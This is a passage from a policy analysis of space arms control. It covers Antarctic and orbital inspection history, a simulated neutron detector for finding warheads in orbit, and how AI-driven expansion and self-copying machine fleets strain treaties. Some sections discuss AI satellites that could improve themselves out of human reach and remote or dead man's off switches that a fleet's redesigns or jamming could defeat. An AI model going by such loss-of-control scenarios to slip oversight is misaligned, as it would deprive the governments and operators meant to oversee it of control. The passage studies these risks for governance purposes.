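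A narrower agreement might be enough to keep the peace at the Moon's south pole. The United States, China and Russia could agree on how far apart to land, how large safety zones may be, and how much of a sunlit ridge or ice deposit one base may occupy, without deciding who shares in the profits. Poorer countries would get less than they sought in 1979, but the agreement would address the most likely cause of a clash before any of the three powers has a base to defend.

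## Checking compliance: open access in Antarctica, almost none in orbit

In 1963 New Zealand sent observers to look for treaty violations at two American stations in Antarctica, McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States carried out its own inspections in 1964, which included two Soviet stations. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 60 inspections between the treaty's entry into force and early 2024. No government has ever had a right to look inside another's satellite, so having no known violations is much weaker evidence of compliance in orbit than in Antarctica.

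### Surprise visits on the ice

A Consultative Party that wants to inspect tells the others who its observers are. It does not have to say where they are going or get permission from the station's owner or a country that claims the land. In 2020 American inspectors visited three stations in New Zealand's claimed sector without informing New Zealand. They also entered a protected area, which showed that conservation restrictions do not keep inspectors out.

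Herman Phleger told senators that the inspections would guard against violations and also give governments practical experience of inspection, which the Soviet Union was then refusing elsewhere. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) credits the Antarctic example with preparing the way for the inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. If so, the effect was slow, since nearly thirty years passed before the Soviet Union let Americans inspect its missile bases.

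Sixty inspections amount to just under one a year, though a single inspection can cover many places. Britain's eight inspections covered 138 sites. The United States has carried out the most inspections, with 17. Most countries with territorial claims inspect mainly in their own sectors. Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else, and Britain has done so only twice. The Soviet Union disliked inspection in general and made little use of its right to inspect. Russia joined the United States for two inspections in 2012, and China has carried out two, in 1990 and 2015.

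In 2020 the American team notified the Italian, South Korean and Chinese stations about 36 hours before it reached the first of them. All three let the team see everything, and it found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, whom the treaty allows for peaceful work. Australian inspectors visited six sites in the same season, and the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* also reports full access and no breaches.

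But the Australian trip also showed that coverage is uneven. Four of the six sites had never been inspected, and nobody had inspected Russia's Molodezhnaya station on the ground since 1983. Meanwhile, Australian and American inspectors visited the construction site of China's Qinling station within two months of each other. Press and McGee write that inspectors have never reached some facilities, mainly because travel is expensive and difficult. They suggest more aerial inspections, which the treaty already allows. An aircrew could count buildings and vehicles but could not tell whose signals an antenna was receiving.

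Inspectors on the ground also have trouble with antennas. They usually give notice for safety reasons, and 36 hours' notice is long enough to switch off a receiver or delete a file, though not to hide a runway. Inspectors also need to compare what they see with the advance declarations that the treaty requires, but by 2023 only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed a report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. According to CSIS, hardly any party reports its military personnel and equipment.

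If inspectors did find a breach, no central authority could act on it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Antarctic Treaty* lists the ways to settle a dispute as negotiation, arbitration and, if every party to the dispute agrees, the International Court of Justice. The inspections are good evidence that nobody has built a missile base in Antarctica, because one would be large and take years to build, but they are poor evidence about what satellite dishes are for.

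### The ocean floor and the Moon

Any party to the Seabed Treaty may observe another's activities on the deep seabed, but it has to find them first, and few countries own vehicles that can search the deep ocean. The three reviews that found full compliance with the treaty had no inspection body to rely on. They recorded that no party had reported a breach, which is weaker evidence of compliance than an inspection would provide.

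The Outer Space Treaty gives countries the right to visit each other's equipment on the Moon, but none has used it. The Apollo 12 astronauts visited an earlier lander in 1969, but it was American. Because the right is reciprocal, a government that turns visitors away can expect the same treatment. The treaty also requires visitors to give advance notice, which matters less than it would on Earth because the trip from Earth takes several days and everyone can watch the launch.

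If the planned American and Chinese-Russian bases are built a few kilometres apart near the Moon's south pole, inspection will become much easier, because each side will have people or rovers close by and a large weapon on bare ground is hard to hide. The Outer Space Treaty opens stations to "representatives" of other parties but does not specify whether a rover can be one. It would help if the bases' owners settled that before the first request to visit.

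### How orbit came to have no inspectors

In arms talks, it was usually the United States that demanded inspection and the Soviet Union that refused it, but by 1962 American officials had their own reasons to keep inspectors away. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes the debate using declassified White House documents.

In 1962 President Kennedy set up a secret committee of officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites. The office's existence was itself secret until 1992. Defence officials feared that foreign inspectors near American spacecraft would learn what the satellites could do, which is the difficulty Coe and Vaynman described.

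The committee also doubted that inspection would work. Officials might examine some spacecraft before launch, but the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. The members found a ban unacceptable with or without inspectors, so they unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose any ban.

Kennedy rejected the advice. In a July 1962 memo, he asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects". He told officials to find out how well American sensors could detect nuclear weapons in space without other countries' cooperation.

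The Soviet Union had similar worries. In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been very wary of inspection, and Garthoff replied that Washington would not insist on it. Soon afterwards Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, publicly proposed that the two countries declare a ban. This exchange led to Resolution 1884, the General Assembly's call that October to keep such weapons out of orbit. Neither the resolution nor Article IV, which later made the ban binding, provided for inspectors.

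Kennedy's officials considered the matter still open. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in 1963 that unforeseen events might make "additional assurance" desirable later. One adviser thought there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit.

### Program 922

For a time the United States planned to inspect satellites with its own spacecraft. Program 922 was to send a non-nuclear interceptor close to a suspect satellite, and its planners considered fitting it with detectors for nuclear material. The interceptor never flew, even in a test. Porteous says the program lost its funding to the Vietnam War, and a recent technical study also cites immature technology. The two nuclear-armed interceptors that the United States developed could destroy certain satellites but not examine them. One could reach only satellites below about 370 kilometres, and the other needed 36 hours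 of tracking before launch.

*Monitoring Space Weaponry* (Garrity, Gore and colleagues, 1988), a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, gave another reason why the gap lasted. While both superpowers seemed content to keep weapons out of space, the United States saw no need to develop ways of finding them. The study also warned that a weapon in orbit might give off no signal until someone used it, and that inspectors might have to probe it with neutrons or gamma rays.

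### Detecting a warhead by its neutrons

In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (2025), Areg Danagoulian, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works out how an inspector might use radiation already present in space instead of a beam of its own. *Nature* published the study on 8 July 2026.

Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and throw some neutrons back into space. A few decay on the way, and the Earth's magnetic field traps the protons they leave behind. The most energetic protons are densest between about 1,800 and 3,700 kilometres above the magnetic equator. Cosmos 2553 orbits at 2,000 kilometres, within that band.

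Danagoulian imagines a hydrogen bomb in that orbit, with a heavy uranium case about 50 centimetres by 20. When a fast proton hits uranium, it knocks many neutrons loose. For a proton with an energy of E, measured in billions of electronvolts, the average number is roughly

50 × (E − 0.12)

A proton with an energy of 1 frees about 44 neutrons. The bomb would give off about 91 billion neutrons in six hours, or about three orbits of the Earth.

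The inspector would carry a detector 30 centimetres square and just over 10 centimetres deep. It has two layers of plastic blocks that flash when a neutron strikes them. Protons and electrons from the radiation belt also make the plastic flash, so thin diamond sensors cover each block. The detector discards any signal that appears in the diamond and the plastic together, because a charged particle triggers both, while most neutrons pass through the diamond without triggering it.

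Neutrons also come from the atmosphere below and from the inspector itself. To reject these, the detector counts only neutrons that hit both layers. It uses the positions of the two hits, the time between the flashes and the energy of the first flash to calculate whether each neutron came from the direction of the suspect satellite.

At a distance of 4 kilometres, about seven of the bomb's neutrons would cross the detector each hour. It would record only one in 240 of them, because most would fail to trigger both layers correctly and the diamond sensors would blank out part of the time. That comes to about five neutrons a week. With that average, the chance of recording none in a week is under 1%, so a week of monitoring would almost certainly reveal the bomb. Ten detectors would need less than a day. At 1 kilometre, where the signal is 16 times stronger, ten would need about an hour.

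These results come from a computer simulation. According to the journal's press release, *A method for detecting nuclear weapons in space* (2026), further work is needed to test whether the method is feasible. Danagoulian has not built the detector, and notes that radiation, heat and the vacuum of space could all affect it.

Because a single neutron would count as a detection, the filters have to be nearly perfect. If one stray neutron a week got through on average, a satellite without a bomb would set off the alarm in 63% of weeks. Protons also knock some neutrons out of the metal in ordinary satellites, so inspectors would need to know how many to expect from a harmless satellite of the same size. The study did not cover shielding, which a state hiding a bomb would surely consider. Plastic or water around the bomb would absorb or slow many of the neutrons, but it would add weight and produce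 gamma rays that another instrument might detect.

The method also needs plenty of energetic protons, and there are far fewer at 500 kilometres, where many communications satellites fly. A bomb at that height could still do great harm, since Starfish Prime exploded at 400 kilometres. A state that feared detection by this method could choose a lower orbit.

Danagoulian picked 4 kilometres because satellites have come that close before without causing a serious crisis. In 2022 a Russian satellite passed an Intelsat communications satellite at about that distance, and American satellites have flown within 10 kilometres of several Russian ones. But those encounters mostly involved passing or watching, and they took place about 36,000 kilometres up, far above the protons the method needs. Spending a week beneath a satellite that a government has publicly accused of carrying a warhead could provoke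 a stronger reaction.

### Three hundred inspectors

Checking every satellite this way would take a large fleet. At one week each, the 15,800 or so working satellites need 15,800 weeks of observation, and one inspector can supply 52 of those a year:

15,800 ÷ 52 ≈ 304

It would take 304 inspectors to look at every satellite once a year if travel took no time, and 608 if each inspector needed an extra week to reach its next satellite.

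Travel could take much longer than that. Satellites circle the Earth in differently tilted planes, and turning an orbit by 60 degrees takes a change in velocity equal to the orbital speed, about 7.5 kilometres a second in low orbit. Operators can save fuel by waiting for two orbits to drift into line, but this can take months. These figures also assume an altitude of 2,000 kilometres, while most satellites are lower and would need more than a week.

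Inspectors don't need to check every satellite every year, though, because one that was harmless on arrival stays harmless unless another spacecraft delivers a bomb to it. If 4,000 new satellites went up in a year, 77 inspectors could check each of them once. A government would do better to start with the few its intelligence services already suspected. One inspector could visit perhaps two dozen of those a year if they were in similar orbits.

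Inspecting satellites before launch is cheaper still. A few hundred rockets a year carry everything that reaches orbit, and an inspector at a launch site can put a detector beside the satellite instead of kilometres away. Cotterell is studying whether the safeguards used for civilian nuclear material could cover spacecraft before launch. This would need the launching state's consent, which Eisenhower could not get in 1960.

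### Proposals from 2026

In May 2026 three research organisations gathered officials and independent experts in Geneva to discuss how to check compliance with the nuclear ban. Their report, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, June 2026), concludes that verification is difficult but increasingly feasible, and that no single method would be enough. The main options differ in how much they depend on the satellite's owner.

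| Method | Does the owner have to cooperate? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the launch site | Yes | The launching state can refuse |
| Tracking a satellite's position and behaviour | No | Does not reveal what is inside |
| Neutron or gamma-ray detector on a nearby satellite | No | Needs a close approach; shielding may weaken the signal |
| X-ray image taken with two inspecting satellites | In practice, yes | All three satellites must stay in a straight line |

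Several participants thought these methods could tell a bomb from a nuclear power source, given a good enough view. This distinction will matter more if countries launch reactors for the Moon, since a reactor also contains uranium. Porteous proposes that states announce nuclear-powered spacecraft in advance to prevent false alarms.

Almost nobody in Geneva expected governments to reopen the Outer Space Treaty or negotiate a formal inspection protocol. The participants preferred to start with shared tracking data and published declarations, and let states gradually accept inspection as normal. Some doubted that a check led by the United States would persuade anyone, because the accused state would call it rigged. They suggested giving the data or the instruments to neutral countries, which could reach their own conclusions. This seems wise after the dispute over Cosmos 2553, when other governments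 could not examine the American intelligence.

The same three organisations published a second report on 23 November, the day the Sputnik-S allegations appeared. According to Cotterell, it again calls verification feasible and recommends pursuing it even if progress is slow. Its options include joint tests of detection methods, invitations to inspect satellites before launch, and rules for handling disputed evidence. Such rules would be useful even with a perfect detector, because governments would still have to agree that the data came from the right satellite and that nobody had altered it.

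A United Nations paper on verification argues that states can begin this work before they agree on any new duty to allow inspection, because early research need not prejudge later negotiations. Program 922 is a good reason to start early, because no state had a working inspector to offer when the treaty opened for signature in 1967.

### Russia stops registering military satellites

Governments are losing some of the information they had about satellites. Under the Registration Convention, adopted in 1974, a state must give the UN Secretary-General each satellite's launch date and place, basic orbit and general function. Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026) reports that Russia has told the UN it will stop providing these details for satellites its defence ministry operates. A Russian law that took effect on 1 January 2026 stops the ministry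 from passing the details to the civilian authorities.

The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, who tracks launches, spotted the change in UN documents and says it breaks the convention. The first satellite missing from the Russian list was Cosmos 2600, launched on 5 February. Russia has not withdrawn from the convention.

Other countries could never tell from registration whether a satellite carried a bomb, since a state could describe the satellite's general function in a vague phrase. Their radars and telescopes will still detect Russian launches. The greater loss is diplomatic, because the Geneva participants had named fuller registration as one of the easiest first steps, and Russia has now stopped registering the satellites that matter most, even under the existing system.

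Four days before the Sputnik-S reports, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text of their agreement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention space or verification and sets no date. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that President Trump's trip to Asia produced few tangible results. Still, the dialogue would include the only three countries with large programmes of both nuclear weapons and military satellites, and nuclear risks plainly include a satellite with a warhead.

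### Whether an unchecked ban is better than none

Kennedy's advisers feared that the Soviet Union might secretly break a ban on orbiting bombs while the United States kept it. Kennedy accepted the ban partly because the likely alternative was no ban. The United States gave up little, since it had already decided against putting bombs in orbit, and the ban meant that deploying them would do more political damage to the Soviet Union. Given what officials knew in 1963, Kennedy was probably right to accept it.

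A few hidden bombs would also have changed little in 1963, since each side already had many missiles on the ground. The adviser who would have worried about 100 to 500 objects was evidently willing to accept fewer. But if the estimates for Sputnik-S are right, one explosion could now disable a large share of the satellites in low orbit. A ban under which a single violation could go undetected therefore gives much less protection than it did in 1963, although its wording has hardly changed.

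Even an unreliable inspector could help. In the earlier example of two states that fear being second, each stays unarmed only while it puts the chance of its rival arming below 12.5%. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a suspect satellite carries a bomb, and would take a bomb on board to mean that its rival has decided to arm. It sends a detector that finds a bomb only half the time. In 100 such cases, 20 satellites would carry a bomb, and the detector would miss 10 of them. The other 80 would be harmless. After a clean result, the chance of a bomb is therefore 10 in 90, or about 11%, which is just below the threshold, so the government stays unarmed.

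The June report also argues that a state might not launch a bomb it expects others to find. But detection deters only if violations have consequences. Russia could veto any Security Council response, and the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that Washington avoids acting on violations would apply to orbit too. Some participants in Geneva therefore wanted satellites that could better survive radiation, so that a bomb would do less damage even if nobody punished the state that launched it.

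The Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2024), part of a non-profit that advises the American government, notes that many policymakers in Washington doubt whether a space treaty can be verified. It says the answer depends on the treaty's terms, the available technology and how far the parties trust each other. The terms matter a great deal because an inspector can search for the uranium in a nuclear warhead, but a satellite that could ram another has no such signature.

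The United States can also comply with an unchecked nuclear ban without giving up anything it is known to want. Under the wider ban that Russia and China proposed, it would have to remove its orbital weapons with no way to know whether Russia and China had removed theirs.

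## Timing and signatories: what AI-driven expansion changes

Five conditions helped states agree on the treaties of 1959 to 1979. Almost nobody had reached the places the treaties covered, it was unclear who would lead there, only a few governments could go, nobody expected to make much money soon, and the superpowers shared a fear of nuclear war. 80,000 Hours lists the Antarctic and seabed treaties among the precedents worth studying for space, but does not work out the comparison. Any claim about whether these conditions would return during AI-driven expansion is therefore an inference from the historical record, and the answer varies with distance from Earth.

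### Earth orbit and the places beyond it

Earth orbit is no longer empty. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites carrying AI chips, about 63 times the number now working. According to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), this is the first network the United States has authorised for processing data in orbit. Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) reports that the network, Starmind, would use satellites measuring 70 to 75 metres, flying between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. Farther out, a few probes have visited asteroids, but nobody mines them or keeps weapons there.

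The space economy reached $613 billion in 2025, and Brookings' *Artemis II and the rapid rise of a global space economy* (2026) puts the commercial share at 78%. Nearly all of it comes from satellites around the Earth and the services they support. Asteroids today have little or no economic value, which is how American officials saw Antarctica in 1957.

Few organisations can launch much into space, but the most important is a company, and companies cannot sign treaties. The United States made more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025, according to Barentine and Venkatesan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that SpaceX carries out five of every six American launches. Automation could later increase the number of major launchers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a country with few people but enough raw materials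 could build an enormous industry once robots did the work. A ban would then need many more signatories than the Antarctic Treaty's original twelve.

The fear of nuclear war remains, and advanced AI adds another. In *Escape Velocity*, Leicht compares letting an AI recklessly improve itself aboard satellites that nobody could reach to launching a missile of unclear purpose, and concludes that rivals should keep the ability to destroy such satellites. Fear of AI in orbit could therefore persuade the superpowers to keep weapons ready for use there, whereas their shared fear of nuclear war led them to ban nuclear weapons from orbit in 1963.

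| Condition | Antarctica in 1959 | Earth orbit in 2026 | Asteroids and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons in place | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leader unknown | Yes | No, at least in launches | Partly |
| Few capable actors | Yes | Yes, but one is a company | Yes, until automated industry spreads |
| Low immediate value | Yes | No | Yes, until mining pays |
| Shared fear | Nuclear fallout and a new arms race | Loss of satellites, though some states would lose far more | Runaway AI, or a rival's industrial lead |

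By this comparison, a new ban modelled on the Antarctic Treaty has its best chance far from the Earth, where there is least to prohibit for now. That supports both the case for early bans and Gray's suspicion that states give up only what they do not want.

### From decades to years

Seven years passed between Eisenhower's speech on space and the Outer Space Treaty's entry into force. The negotiators had that much time because people took decades to do much in space. Those who expect AI to shorten that interval argue that building more factories today achieves little without workers to staff them. If robots can do the work, industry can manufacture its workers too and put most of its output into growing.

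Binder uses official American tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. If the economy reinvested everything, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take 20 months. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Before that, it expects AI to direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

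Binder's tables describe factories on Earth, so applying the figures to space is an optimistic inference, because a plant on the Moon would not have 402 industries to buy from. Even if it could make 99% of its own parts by weight, it would need 10,000 tonnes from Earth to grow to a million tonnes, and every doubling in size would double the freight.

Rockets have developed more slowly. Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026) reports that SpaceX's Starship, a very large rocket meant to be fully reusable, first reached orbit in September 2026 after a decade of development. The company's first rocket had reached orbit 18 years earlier, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch first Starlink V3 satellites to orbit on Starship* (2026). On its next flight, in November, Starship launched 26 satellites, but a fault sent the booster into the Gulf of Mexico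 instead of back to its tower. EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026) says SpaceX had not yet found the cause.

SpaceX's Starmind licence calls for the first satellites by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026), and Inquisitr reports that all one million must be in orbit by 2040. Spread over thirteen years, that is about 77,000 satellites a year. Leicht expects a Starship-class rocket to carry a few dozen AI satellites. At 30 per launch, SpaceX would need about 2,600 launches a year, or seven a day, compared with a few hundred a year worldwide now. Leicht also lists cooling, fast links between satellites and maintenance as unsolved problems.

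Even on Earth, the start would be slow. Binder, interviewed in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, expects overall production to take several years to double after AI can do human work, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in another two. A person who reposted the interview commented that the calculations show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This objection is reasonable, because input-output tables can show what machines could build but not whether governments and investors would let them.

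A slow beginning is compatible with a short period for negotiation. What matters for a treaty is the time between the moment governments take rapid settlement seriously and the moment someone has achieved it. William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, guesses that this might be only a few years. The treaties of the Cold War offer a rough test, although MacAskill does not make the comparison:

- Antarctica took a little over three years, from Dulles's decision to favour demilitarization in March 1958 to the treaty's entry into force.
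- Outer space took seven years from Eisenhower's proposal.
- The Moon Agreement took fourteen from Argentina's.

Only the Antarctic timetable would fit, and that treaty had twelve parties and no industry to offend.

If AI develops slowly, early rules may matter even more. Stone, a researcher on space governance, argues that companies and states would have more time to secure asteroids, the lunar poles and launch capacity before powerful AI arrived. Whoever held these could use AI to make their advantage permanent.

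### When the leader is known

In the earlier worked example, both sides wanted a ban only while each had between a 40% and a 60% chance of leading. A state that clearly led in AI could quickly move outside that range. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start would give the leader four times its rival's output. Applying this to arms control is an inference, but a small one, since Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon.

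Launch capacity may determine who controls space before AI does. In a podcast described in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why Starship could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. They ask whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space, and whether dominance there could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break deterrence but hold back from using it. That would not reassure a rival much, because its security would depend on American restraint that no treaty required.

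The outcome could stay uncertain for longer for several reasons. A different conversation, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, raises the possibility that authoritarian states might lead in industry even if they lose the race to advanced AI. China already makes most of the world's solar panels, which Leicht expects to become a bottleneck for AI in orbit. Rivals could also jam or hack American satellites, blind them with lasers from the ground, or attack launch sites.

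Parrack and Davidson think the American launch lead could shape a wider bargain between the United States and China. As in the worked example, the weaker side could compensate the stronger one for accepting a ban. China might, for example, offer secure supplies of panels in return for a promise not to block its launches. What China offers has to be something the United States cannot soon make for itself, so its value would fall as American factories became automated. A bargain therefore looks more likely before an AI leader has built up its industry than afterwards.

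### Companies that own the rockets and the AI

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states more responsible for what their citizens do in space than international law usually would. It treats a company's work in space as a national activity that the "appropriate" state must authorise and supervise. The Soviet Union had originally wanted to reserve space for governments, and Article VI was the compromise that allowed companies to operate there.

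On paper, SpaceX is an easy case. It is an American company launching from American soil, so all million Starmind satellites would count as an American activity. If SpaceX deliberately rammed a Chinese satellite with one, China could hold the United States responsible without proving that anyone in Washington had ordered it.

Supervision is the weaker half of the rule, because a government that suspended SpaceX's licences over a breach would ground most of its own country's launches. Barentine and Venkatesan think the United States is already giving way to commercial companies on its duties under Article VI. Companies have also begun to operate satellites for military clients. *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* concludes that private involvement is neither inherently stabilising nor destabilising, but needs far better governance.

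With Starmind, one company would own the rockets, the satellites and the AI hardware aboard. Leicht points out that the United States would have legal jurisdiction over the satellites but little practical control over them. Officials can send police to a data centre on Earth or cut its power, but in orbit they would have to hope that the company obeyed a court order, or shoot down American satellites. Officials would have the most control just before launch. But Starbase, the Texas town from which Starship flies, has a SpaceX executive as its mayor, and the agencies that license rockets and radio links were not designed to supervise AI.

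A company could also spread its activities across borders. An American firm might run an AI on satellites owned by a subsidiary in Luxembourg and launched from New Zealand. The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state, so each government could say that another was responsible. Leicht expects space companies to seek out favourable jurisdictions, and 80,000 Hours asks whether countries will compete to offer the loosest rules, as some do when they register merchant ships. Article VII limits the problem a little by making a state liable for damage if it launches an object, pays for the launch, or lends its territory or facilities. New Zealand would therefore have a reason to ask what was on board.

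### Who answers for a fleet that copies itself

The Outer Space Treaty's drafters assumed that every machine in space would come from Earth. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over an object that was "launched into outer space" and appears on its register. If machines in space built copies of themselves from local rock and doubled in number every year, after ten years there would be about a thousand for each one sent from Earth. Over 99.9% of them would never have been launched, at least in the ordinary sense.

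Article VI should still cover the copies, because it applies to activities and not only to objects. If a company sets up a self-copying plant on an asteroid, the plant's growth is part of the company's activity, and the company's state must make sure the results comply with the treaty. This reading is an inference from the text, and no dispute has tested it. It is harder to apply if the company goes bankrupt or loses control of the machines. The state could then argue that the activity was no longer national, and other governments could reply that it had authorised the first machine and was responsible for the rest.

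Liability for damage would be even harder to assign. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state pays for harm to another state's spacecraft in space only if it or persons for whom it is responsible were at fault. An AI system is not a legal person, so if a fleet redesigned its own cargo launcher and a stray load destroyed a station, the victim would have to find a human mistake, perhaps in letting the fleet redesign itself without review.

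One fix would be a rule of descent, under which a machine built in space takes the registration of the machine that built it. The launching state would then be responsible for every generation, which would give it a strong motive to limit copying before it authorised the first launch. But registration only identifies the responsible state, which would also need some way to stop the fleet.

80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, so that a settlement can change course if the world agrees that it should. Leicht goes further for AI satellites, calling for remote oversight, a government-controlled off switch, and possibly a "dead man's switch" that shuts them down if contact is lost. In a self-copying fleet, either switch would have to survive every redesign, and engineers would need to check this in copies that no human had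 built. An enemy could also exploit a dead man's switch by jamming the signal long enough to shut down the whole fleet.

### What a year's notice is worth

A state must give a year's notice before leaving the Outer Space Treaty, which is supposed to let other states respond before it may lawfully do what the treaty forbids. In 1967, a year was short compared with the time needed to develop a new spacecraft. By contrast, TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026) reports that the FCC approved a million satellites a little under ten months after SpaceX applied. Approval is much quicker than deployment, but the speed of this one suggests how much a government can set in motion within the notice period.

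Fast growth during the year does not in itself help the state that is leaving, because a rival with similar industry grows just as quickly. The danger is a head start. If industry doubles every *d* years, a state that begins *h* years early leads by a factor of

2^(h/d)

Suppose a state prepares in secret for one year before it gives notice of withdrawal, and its rival starts only when the notice arrives. If strength doubles every year, the first state is twice as strong as its rival when the withdrawal takes effect. If strength doubles every three months, it is 16 times as strong. The secret preparation could be lawful, because the treaty does not forbid preparation on Earth.

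MacAskill suggests that laws made for an age of advanced AI could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, so that they last for a fixed amount of change. Computation would be a bad measure of the notice period for withdrawing from a treaty, because faster AI would shorten the notice just when ministers and parliaments, who still deliberate at human speed, most needed time.

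Leaving the Antarctic Treaty takes at least four years and requires a majority to approve an amendment first. Such a slow exit would protect rivals better, but it might also tempt a state in a hurry to cheat instead of leaving. A long notice period is therefore useful mainly if inspectors can spot preparations. Ezell (2022) proposes a verification agency for space and regular scanning for new risks, partly because of the dangers transformative AI could bring.

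### Halting or dividing claims

A temporary halt to claims beyond the Solar System, such as MacAskill's clause requiring international agreement first, is the easiest to accept of the proposals for AI-driven expansion. Like the Antarctic arrangement, it postpones a question that states cannot settle and requires no one to give up something they already hold, though the comparison is an inference.

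Antarctica and space differ in what a state gains by getting there. The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims removed the reward for sending people to the Antarctic Peninsula, but a fleet that reaches an asteroid or another star gets the metal and energy whether or not anyone recognises its title. MacAskill calls the likely result "seizers keepers". The Outer Space Treaty already forbids national claims, but the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates let companies own what they extract. A halt on expansion would therefore have to cover large-scale resource use as well as claims, as the 1991 ban on Antarctic mining does, because banning claims alone would leave the main motive in place.

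A halt on resource use inside the Solar System would achieve more but be much harder to obtain. MacAskill estimates that a promise not to seize unclaimed resources would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by roughly nine orders of magnitude, because so little of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. The Antarctic mining ban required no comparable sacrifice from its parties. MacAskill thinks American and Chinese leaders might still accept limits on growth, because a very fast boom could remove both from power. Binder is less hopeful, since a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that did not, and "someone would say yes."

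The halt could take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's, one of the triggers MacAskill suggests. The rule would need to define the space economy carefully. Brookings' figure of $613 billion is already about half of 1% of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. Nobody has sold any metal from an asteroid yet, so services such as satellite television could trigger a rule intended for mining. If the rule counted only industry that used materials from space, the trigger would come later and leave less time. An industry at 1% of the Earth's present economy would match it in under seven years if it doubled every year, and in about 20 months if it doubled every three months.

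Dividing the resources in advance would go further than the Antarctic parties did, since their freeze on claims let them avoid deciding who owned what. MacAskill admits he has no good answer to who should receive a share, whether future generations or digital minds would count, or how much freedom people should have in using what they got. 80,000 Hours warns that sharing everything would leave little reason to go to space, but sees merit in clear rules for especially large windfalls. Such a rule could let a company keep everything it earned from an ordinary mine and share only earnings above a very high threshold. That would avoid the main objection of the investors who fought the Moon Agreement, because they would lose nothing unless their earnings passed that threshold.

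Sharing has one advantage over a freeze when the leader is already known. A freeze requires the leader to wait and gives the others only time. A windfall rule gives weaker states an income that depends on the agreement, and it lets the leader expand without making everyone else fear the result. But the rule works only if weaker states can collect, and a company or state with most of the Solar System's industry could stop paying. Weaker states would need leverage from the beginning, such as shared control of launch sites or of the fleet's off switch.

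## Distance and propulsion: whether a weapons ban can work between stars

A remote off switch is useful only if its signal arrives in time, and a signal to a settlement 10 light-years away takes ten years. Only about a dozen stars are that close. The treaties of 1959 to 1979 relied on visits, complaints and the threat of a response, which work only if the parties can reach each other within days or months.

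### Which treaties apply beyond the Solar System

The Moon Agreement covers only the Solar System, so its ban on hostile acts does not extend to other stars. The Outer Space Treaty has no such limit. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, calls it the only codified international law that applies to interstellar space.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction in the space between planets, so settlers in a free-floating habitat could legally keep conventional weapons. Haqq-Misra reads the article more broadly, as keeping weapons of every kind out of space beyond Earth orbit. On a strict interpretation, settlements around other stars could never have weapons, which Haqq-Misra admits is idealistic.

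A more serious gap is that the parties to the Outer Space Treaty are all states on Earth, so settlers who declared independence would not be among them. Most legal scholars treat the treaty as customary law, which can bind states that never signed, but settlers who recognised no court on Earth might not accept that it bound them.

Haqq-Misra describes one way to adapt the Outer Space Treaty, the "celestial subjectivity model", which defines outer space as everything beyond a people's home planet. Under this model, settlers could not put nuclear weapons in orbit around their own planet. They could still keep nuclear missiles in silos on the ground, as the treaty allows states on Earth to do.

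A new treaty could close these gaps if states signed it. Haqq-Misra's working hypothesis, based on the Moon Agreement and the law of the sea, is that too few spacefaring states would join new space treaties for them to matter.

### A starship needs no warhead

An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

(γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

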